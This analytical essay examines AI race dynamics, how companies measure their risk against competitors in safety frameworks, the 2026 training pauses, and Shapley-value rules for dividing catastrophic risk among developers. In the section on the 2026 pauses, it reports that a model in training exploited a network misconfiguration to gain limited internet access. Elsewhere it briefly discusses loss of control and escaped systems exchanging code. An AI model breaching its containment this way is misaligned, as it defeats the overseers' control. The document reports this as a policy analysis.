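*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

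Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, since a team that drops every precaution raises its score by only one point.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than a rival's win. The cost is an extra probability ε of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the cost balance when:

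s = µ / (e × n), so risk of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero. If µ is lower, adding teams makes every team less careful. Each team wins less often, so it expects to lose less from its own carelessness, while the benefit of a slightly better score stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues derive separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the three formulas give these risks:

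| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, and that lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. A reckless team then wins only if every team is weak, which is less likely with more teams, so at µ = 10 five teams are safer than two. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case, and halving it would reduce the 60% in the table to 20%.

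Leave-one-out risk holds the other teams' behavior fixed, so it misses each team's effect on their safety choices. In the model's 60% case, all five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk is the same whoever wins. Removing one team without changing the others' choices would leave the risk at 60%, which makes every leave-one-out figure zero. In the model, however, the remaining four teams would raise their safety to 0.5, and the risk would fall to 50%. Each team therefore adds 10 percentage points to the risk, entirely through its effect on the others.

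### Budgets, pauses and hidden models

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different approach to reach a similar conclusion about the number of developers. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed, and the winning system is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

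That is the "rivals would do it anyway" argument, with every firm acting on it at once. In the model, a developer can also reduce the total risk, as when a government project that puts safety first leads private competitors to be more careful. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, the extra resources can also make it safer, because some of them go to safety. A firm's compute is therefore a poor measure of its contribution to the risk in this model too.

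In two recent models, developers watch and respond to one another. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each advance their technology until they stop for good. Only the leader's technology determines the rate of disaster, as in the threshold model where the largest run is decisive. A firm keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in profit from doing so exceeds the rate of disaster. A rival close behind makes that gain larger, which gives the leader a reason to continue.

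In one example with illustrative parameters, a firm whose rival made no progress would stop once the cumulative risk of disaster reached about 44%, while two evenly matched firms would continue until it reached about 78%. The rivalry alone accounts for the 34-point difference. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both can rationally race forever, which makes disaster certain.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention. Here firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' maximum speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading system gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate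 β with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises how dangerous a race would be:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that firms give up if both slow to the speed of safety research. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up if it slows down alone. It is higher because the firm's rival gains on it. Between the two cutoffs, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival reciprocates. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with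 0.3448 from racing immediately. If the rival reciprocates, both stay safe permanently. A firm's decision to slow down can therefore remove the whole risk or only delay it, depending on what the other firm does next.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in the middle range. If a firm can hide its internal models for long enough, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues appear to conflict with this because they found that information increases risk, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Information about a rival's capability is dangerous if a company can use it only to decide how many corners to cut, but it is useful if the company can also use it to reward restraint and punish cheating. The second case seems more realistic, since companies release new models every few months.

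Most of this work concerns two players, so we can't learn from it what a fourth or tenth developer adds. Fudenberg and Koh extend one result from *Racing to Ruin* to more firms, finding that the limit on how far the race goes still holds if everyone can see who has stopped. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two identical rivals, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may make the real race larger.

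Experiments on races have a different weakness. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), players choose between a safe step and a faster unsafe one, and unsafe steps can lead to a large loss for the winner. Because only the winner bears this risk, the game tests how people behave in a race but not how they act when a catastrophe would harm everyone.

### Misuse, loss of control and accidents

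Accidents such as a security lapse or a badly isolated test come closest to being independent risks. Another company could have avoided an incident like OpenAI's in July 2026 by running its tests differently. If the chance of a catastrophic accident is small at each company, leave-one-out figures work well, as in the 1% row of the first table. Shared suppliers or software would add some correlation between the companies' risks.

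If several public models would be equally useful to an attacker, withdrawing any one of them does little to reduce the risk of misuse, because the attacker needs only one. A company whose model offers help that no other does, or has much weaker safeguards than the rest, could account for nearly all of the risk. The independent formula fits better where each model's safeguards might fail separately, because an attacker who can try the models in turn gets another chance with each release. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that if powerful systems can help with AI research, spreading them raises the risk of losing control, since more parties would then have to agree to any pause.

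Loss of control is probably the risk most strongly correlated across developers, because they use similar training methods and may share a mistaken belief that those methods work. If the first sufficiently capable system could block later ones, the forum example fits better than the formula that assumes independence. Racing also matters most for loss of control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. A developer's leave-one-out risk could then be close to zero even if its presence had pushed every other company to move faster and test less.

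## Measuring a developer's risk against its competitors

A leave-one-out figure close to zero is convenient for a company that wants to train or release a model. Since 2024, several leading developers have included comparisons with rivals in their safety policies.

### One model, four baselines

Suppose a company's new model would bring the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 4%. Four possible baselines give four different marginal risks:

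| Baseline | Risk in that world | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5% | 3.5 points |
| Only the AI models of 2023 | 1% | 3 points |
| The company's previous model, with no rival ahead of it | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| A rival's equally capable model, already on sale | 3.9% | 0.1 points |

The rival baseline gives the smallest figure because most of the increase happened when the rival released its model.

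Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe these baselines in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, along with one more, how well a person performs the same task. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. They generally approve of measuring marginal risk, because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to quantify, and object mainly to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

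The baselines also differ in whether they change over time. A world without AI and the models of 2023 are fixed baselines, so the measured risk grows as companies release more dangerous models. A company's previous model and its rivals' latest models change with each release, so the measurement leaves out the risk that earlier releases added.

Some companies use both fixed and moving baselines. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for help with novel biological weapons is set relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help with known biological threats against the tools available in 2021. If a model counts as dangerous by these fixed baselines, both companies can then use a moving baseline that takes their rivals into account when deciding how strongly to protect it.

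### What companies have committed to

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies for managing severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

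Under both versions, Anthropic started from strong protections and needed a reason to weaken them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that a rewrite in February 2026 reversed this. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it will now adopt some stronger future ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The reversal matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, because that uncertainty now leaves the weaker protections in place instead of the stronger ones.

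In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem. It had previously promised to reduce the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

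Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the rewrite. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The policy does put conditions on arguments from marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution. Its next risk report must then cover four additional subjects:

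- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it and inform the board and the trust afterwards.

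Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
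| Strong evidence shows that all competitors at that level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay in the situation the collective-action argument describes, where several companies are close together and one of them has weak protections. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

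OpenAI's clause covers a rival that develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must also judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's while sharing evidence that they are. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

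OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models, among other factors when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't attach the clause's three conditions to this routine review.

This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is replacing the framework. Constantin (2026) reported the planned rewrite in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI still used the existing framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the critical level for cyberattacks and required stronger safeguards. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for OpenAI's new training practices as unfinished. OpenAI's *Safety*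 news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the 2025 clause was probably still in force then.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues report that it removed that sentence in September 2025. The new version still allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of less secure public models. Google DeepMind also argued that its security recommendations would have limited social value unless the whole field applied them.

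Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that a given threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two companies each release a model that could guide the same attack. The attack remains possible if either model is removed, so neither is critical under Meta's test, even if the attack was impossible before either existed. The test therefore fails when more than one model could enable the same harm. It is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

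Microsoft and Amazon were less specific. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download, and Amazon compared its models with public research and tools such as internet search.

### Why a careful developer might lower the risk

Suppose a careful developer's most advanced system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and any rival's would have a 30% chance. Whoever builds such a system first determines the outcome, and the careful developer has a 40% chance of being first. The total risk is:

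0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

If the careful developer dropped out, a rival would certainly be first and the risk would rise from 22% to 30%. The developer's marginal contribution is therefore minus 8 percentage points, even though its own system accounts for 4 of the 22 points. This is the most favourable form of the replaceability argument, in which a worse developer would take the careful one's place.

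But if rivals would move more slowly without the careful developer, and their chance of causing a catastrophe would fall below 22%, its participation makes the world more dangerous.

The developer also has to be right that it is more careful than its competitors. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate those of competitors. If three companies each put their own risk at 10% and everyone else's at 30%, all three will conclude that they make the world safer by competing, but at most one of them can be right about those numbers.

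Dropping out permanently is also different from pausing. Suppose the careful developer pauses for a few weeks and its chance of being first falls from 40% to 35%. If it uses the time to reduce its own system's risk from 10% to r, the total becomes:

0.35 × r + 0.65 × 30%

This is lower than 22% if r is below about 7.1%, which means the pause is worthwhile if it removes a little under a third of the developer's own risk. If the pause also led rivals to adopt better practices, cutting their risk from 30% to 29%, r would only need to fall below 9%. So the argument against quitting the race doesn't rule out a short pause, and a small effect on rivals can decide whether a pause helps.

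The argument also justifies continued development better than it justifies weaker safeguards. A company may have to keep up with the frontier to have any influence, but many safeguards cost money without making it fall behind. Company policies tend to treat continued development and weaker safeguards together, partly because some safeguards take time.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 without an agreement that others would do the same. A strict version of the replaceability argument implies that they should not have done so.

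OpenAI had already paused some training in August. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in another incident, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI continued some releases, though. Its safety page lists a document on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

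On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no specific security incident prompted the decision and Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Amodei still calls a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

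He estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, OpenAI's 11-day pause used up about an eighth of a typical lead over American competitors, and Anthropic's six-week pause used up nearly half. Six weeks is also 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese companies. These pauses were long enough to matter commercially but too short to show what happens when a careful company stops competing.

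There is little evidence about how rivals responded to Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If so, Google kept releasing models while Anthropic's training was on hold. But Google had probably trained them before the delay began, so the releases don't show that it sped up to exploit the delay.

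OpenAI has described its September pause as commercially costly. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited this cost to argue for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained about making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. This complaint is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden models make mutual restraint harder to sustain. But OpenAI has an interest in emphasising the cost of its pause, and neither article gives a figure for it.

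Investors don't seem to have treated Anthropic's delay as a disaster. The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is poor evidence, since other news could have moved the price.

A pause might also influence governments and competitors. Williams and Freund thought that a pause by Anthropic would credibly signal serious risk and could help bring about collective action. Within ten weeks of OpenAI's September pause, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publicly asking for shared limits. The pauses may not have caused these requests, and Anthropic had made similar demands before its own pause. A leave-one-out figure would not include the possible benefit of influencing others.

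### Lowering safeguards to a rival's level

A policy that measures a company's risk against its competitors' requires the company to know what their models can do and how well they are protected. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, and published test results may not be comparable. Assessing even its own models is difficult for a company. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had passed the relevant threshold.

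If a company overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards, it may weaken its own protections without good reason. This mistake is more likely when there are several rivals. If a company has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given rival is dangerous and poorly protected, and the errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of making at least one such error across five rivals. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is therefore useful, provided the company has enough information to meet it.

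Even a correct assessment of a developer's marginal risk may not justify weaker safeguards. Suppose a rival's model could help terrorists build a biological weapon and has almost no protections. A company with an equally capable model might reason that blocking such requests is pointless. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same if the company stops blocking them.

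Attackers have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. GovAI's team finds the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since one model might, for example, be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the necessary code.

Suppose 100 potential attackers all use the company's famous model, and only 40 of them would find the rival's obscure one and get it to work. If the company drops its safeguards, the number with access to dangerous help rises from 40 to 100. The company's marginal contribution is 60 attackers, although a model with the same capabilities was already available.

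The reasoning works even less well for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a model. Suppose a chatbot without certain safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year, for instance through bad medical advice. A rival's chatbot with 10 million users would seriously harm 10 people a year. If a company with 90 million users removed the same safeguards, the total would rise to 100. These harms are far smaller than a catastrophe, but the risk of any catastrophic accident that becomes more likely with wider use would also rise when another company removed its safeguards.

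Williams and colleagues suggest that two models, each with a 1% risk of loss of control, could double the probability compared with one. That is nearly right if the risks are independent. Even if both models share the same flaws, each company usually has its own safeguards, such as monitoring and secure test environments, so a company that weakens them adds a separate way to fail. Several escaped systems might also exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

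Competitor baselines also let the least responsible company set the standard. If one developer abandons a safeguard, others can cite it as a reason to do the same. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits this decline, because two companies that both kept such a promise could not keep lowering their safeguards below each other's. But both could still drop to just above the level of a third company that makes no such promise. By contrast, an older comparative principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

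Williams and Freund also worry that the many companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may respond to its rewrite by weakening their own commitments without adopting its new reports and safety goals. Still, Williams and Freund prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. If Anthropic had retained both its pause commitment and its exception for reckless rivals, it would have had an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

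### When every increase looks small

Ziosi and colleagues warn that small marginal risks can hide a growing total, and this can happen even if nobody miscalculates. Suppose ten developers each take one step a month, such as a new training run or release, and each step has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they take 120 steps a year.

| What someone measures | Result |
|---|---|
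| Risk of one step | 1% |
| Risk of all ten developers' steps in one month | 9.6% |
| Risk of one developer's steps over a year, if it were alone | 11.4% |
| Risk of all 120 steps | 70.1% |
| Reduction if one developer stopped for the whole year | 3.8 points |
| Reduction if one developer skipped one step | 0.3 points |

A developer can truthfully report that skipping its next step would reduce the year's risk by only 0.3 percentage points. The same is true of every other step, yet all the steps together make a catastrophe more likely than not.

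The phrase "adds 1%" could also mean that each step raises the risk by 1% of its current level. If the risk starts at 1%, 120 such steps bring it to 3.3%. That is far less alarming, but still more than three times the original risk, even though no single step added more than 0.04 percentage points.

Williams and colleagues compare this accumulation to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, which warned in 2025 that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". The Forum suggested that companies might benefit from harmonising how they use marginal risk.

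A related objection, raised in an online forum, is that a company can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps. Suppose a company refuses any training run that adds more than 1% to the risk. On the log-uniform prior, doubling the record from 10²⁷ FLOP adds 1.6%, so the company must refuse. But it could achieve the same doubling by increasing compute by about 41% twice, and its rule would allow both steps because each adds only about 0.8%.

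The advantage of small steps is that developers can study each model before building the next. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Waiting reduces risk if dangerous behaviour has warning signs and the company is prepared to stop. But it doesn't fix the rule in the example, which would allow the second step even if the company learned nothing from the first.

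The rule needs to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each step. If governments accepted a 5% risk for the year and divided it equally among the 120 steps, each step could carry a risk of only about 0.04%, instead of 1%.

### Keeping track of the total

Somebody would have to estimate that total. Williams and colleagues think risks are more likely to accumulate unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitors them across the industry. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow companies to make comparisons with openly available models when deciding how securely to store a model, but it is less clear whether they may use competitors to justify weaker safety measures.

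Anthropic's risk reports provide some of the necessary information. The company plans to publish one every three to six months, and each must include an estimate of the absolute risk that remains after the company's protections, even when its marginal contribution is small. Williams and Freund welcome this but note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

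Regulators already receive or expect similar reports under California's law and the EU code. A single agency could compare them, but it couldn't calculate the total risk by adding up the companies' estimates, because the total depends on how strongly the companies' failures are correlated. It would also have to require the companies to use the same definition of catastrophe and the same time period.

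OpenAI's leaders proposed another approach on 30 November 2026, in which developers would agree on capability thresholds and prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Every company would face the same thresholds, so none could use a rival's carelessness as an excuse for weaker protections.

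Perplexity is closely related to loss and has the same weakness as a measure of danger. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

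Amodei's legislative proposals put more weight on outside inspection, including mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and independent evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. METR's review at Anthropic gives some idea of what such access can reveal. According to WPXI, METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. To check a claim about marginal risk, an evaluator would need similar access to the competitors named in it.

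## Rules for dividing the total risk among developers

Even a regulator that knew the total risk exactly would need a rule for dividing it. Suppose there are only three developers, A, B and C, whose training runs use 1, 3 and 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As in the simplest threshold model, the risk depends only on the largest run. It would be 1% if A were the only developer, 2% if B's run were the largest, and 6% with C's run. All three have trained their models, so the total is 6%. Five rules would divide it as follows, in percentage points:

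| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| In proportion to compute | 0.43 | 1.29 | 4.29 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Order of arrival (A, B, C) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.83 | 4.83 | 6 |

Equal shares ignore what each developer did. A gets 2 points, although its run alone would pose a risk of only 1%. Dividing by compute ignores how the risk arises, so the shares would stay the same even if B's run were as dangerous as C's.

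The leave-one-out rule assigns no risk to A or B, because C's larger run would remain if either of them were removed. Without C, the risk would fall from 6% to 2%, so the rule assigns 4 percentage points to C and leaves the other 2 unassigned.

Under the order-of-arrival rule, each developer is assigned the risk it added when it trained its model. The shares accurately reflect how the risk grew, but they depend heavily on timing. If C had trained first, it would be assigned all 6 points. The rule also rewards waiting, since B could reduce its share to zero by training just after C.

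The rules diverge further if B enlarges its run to match C's. The total stays at 6%, but every leave-one-out figure is zero, so a charge based on that rule would raise no money. The order-of-arrival rule assigns 5 points to whichever of the two trained first and none to the other. The Shapley value assigns 2.83 points to each.

### Calculating the Shapley shares

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised his rule in the early 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation. It removes the effect of timing by averaging over every possible order of arrival. Three developers can arrive in six orders, and in each one a developer gets the risk it adds to what is already there:

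| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 29 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.83 | 4.83 |

A adds risk only when it comes first, and C adds at least 4 points wherever it comes.

Ten developers can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but this kind of problem has a shortcut that comes from airport landing charges. A runway has to be long enough for the largest plane, and smaller planes can use it at no extra cost. An old rule for setting the charges divides the runway into segments and splits the cost of each equally among the planes that need it. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found that this rule produces exactly the Shapley value.

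The three developers are in the same position as the airlines. All three runs are large enough to create the first point of risk, so each developer gets a third of it. Only B and C reach the next point, so they get half each. C alone creates the last 4 points:

A = 1/3 ≈ 0.33

B = 1/3 + 1/2 ≈ 0.83

C = 1/3 + 1/2 + 4 ≈ 4.83

Thomson (2014) reports in *Cost allocation and airport problems* that people often come up with the segment rule on their own when they first hear of the problem, and that it has been used in practice for many years. The rule also suits ranchers along an irrigation ditch, where each needs only the stretch between the headgate and his own land.

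Thomson requires any acceptable division to pass a "no-subsidy" test, under which no group of developers is assigned more risk than it would create alone. Equal shares fail the test because A is assigned 2 points but would create only 1 alone. Shares proportional to compute pass in this example, but they can fail in others. If the three runs used 3, 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and carried the same risks as before, A would be assigned 1.5 points, which is still more than the 1 it would create alone.

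The test makes sense for risk because, without it, A would be held responsible for danger that only larger runs create. An airline has a different reason to insist on the test, which is that it could build its own shorter runway, but a developer has no similar way to separate itself from its rivals.

Several other rules pass the test too. One equalises what the users save by sharing. It gives A, B and C 0, 1 and 5 points, which is 1 point less for each than it would have alone. Another keeps the shares as equal as the test allows, which gives 1, 1 and 4. The choice between these rules matters much more to A than to C. Since A and B can't have more than 2 points between them, C gets at least 4 under any rule that passes.

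### Independent and shared failures

In the threshold model, the 6% risk is the sum of a 1% chance that the danger threshold lies at or below A's run, a 1% chance that it lies between A's and B's, and a 4% chance that it lies between B's and C's. The Shapley value divides each of these probabilities equally among the developers who would have caused the catastrophe on their own.

The same method works for any catastrophe that one developer is enough to cause. Take the earlier case of three independent developers with a risk of 10% each. Each developer gets the whole of the 8.1% of futures in which it alone fails, half of the 1.8% in which it fails together with one other, and a third of the 0.1% in which all three fail:

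8.1 + 1.8/2 + 0.1/3 ≈ 9.03 points

| | Ecosystem risk | Leave-one-out risk of each | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 9.03 points |
| Fully correlated | 10% | 0 | 3.33 points |

If the three systems can only fail together, each developer is assigned a third of the 10% risk. This avoids the leave-one-out result, in which no developer is responsible for any of that risk. But each developer's share is 3.33 percentage points, compared with 9.03 if the systems fail independently, even though its own system is no safer. A company could therefore reduce its share by copying its rivals' methods.

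Developers with different risks split the chance that both fail equally. If one has a 10% risk and the other an independent 50% risk, the total risk is 55%, including a 5% chance that both fail. The lower-risk developer gets 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 percentage points and the higher-risk one gets 45 + 2.5 = 47.5.

### The conditions behind the rule

The case for the Shapley value rests largely on a proof. Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

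- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two developers who would add the same risk to any group of others get the same share.
- **Null player:** a developer who would add no risk to any group gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** dividing two harms separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing them together.

Each of the other four rules violates at least one of these conditions. Leave-one-out shares may not add up to the total. Order of arrival gives identical developers different shares. Equal shares and shares by compute assign risk to a developer whose models add none.

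Other sets of conditions also lead to the Shapley value. Dubey (1982), in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees*, derived it from properties that a runway charge should have. Napel and Welter, in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, cite a 1985 derivation that keeps efficiency and symmetry and adds just one condition, that a member's share depends only on the difference it makes to each group.

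Symmetry is probably the condition people would dispute most for AI. It gives two developers equal shares if they add the same risk, even if one took every reasonable precaution and the other took none. Napel and Welter mention weighted Shapley values as a remedy when one firm was the ringleader of a cartel, but the weights have to come from a judgement about fault, which the conditions don't supply.

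Linearity also needs some care, because the probabilities of two independent catastrophes don't add up, although the expected deaths do unless both would kill the same people.

### Who counts as a contributor

The proof takes the list of contributors as given. Suppose that A, B and C all buy their chips from one manufacturer, and that none of them could train a model without it. If the manufacturer counts as a fourth contributor, the shares become:

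| | A | B | C | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers only | 0.33 | 0.83 | 4.83 | not counted |
| With the chip maker | 0.08 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.42 |

The chip maker gets more than half of the total because it is necessary for every point of risk, whereas A and B are easy to replace. A's share has fallen by three quarters, even though the training runs haven't changed. Investors, cloud companies and paying users could also be added, and each would reduce the developers' shares further.

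Sempere (2019), one of the rule's keenest advocates, gives a similar example in *Shapley values*. The government of an Indian state of 10 million people vaccinates 30% of them, and a charity raises this to 35% by sending reminders. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of the 500,000 extra vaccinations. If it counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000. Sempere points out that the charity achieves more per dollar than the government under either grouping, so some conclusions hold even though the shares change.

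Companies could exploit this. If A and B merged and kept both runs, their joint share would fall from 1.17 points to 1, and C's would rise from 4.83 to 5. A law would therefore have to fix the list of contributors in advance and disregard corporate structure.

### Worlds that never existed

Unlike a leave-one-out figure, the Shapley value requires the risk for every group of developers, including combinations that nobody has observed. The number of groups grows from seven with three developers to 1,023 with ten. The airport shortcut requires only one figure per developer, but it works only if the largest run determines the risk.

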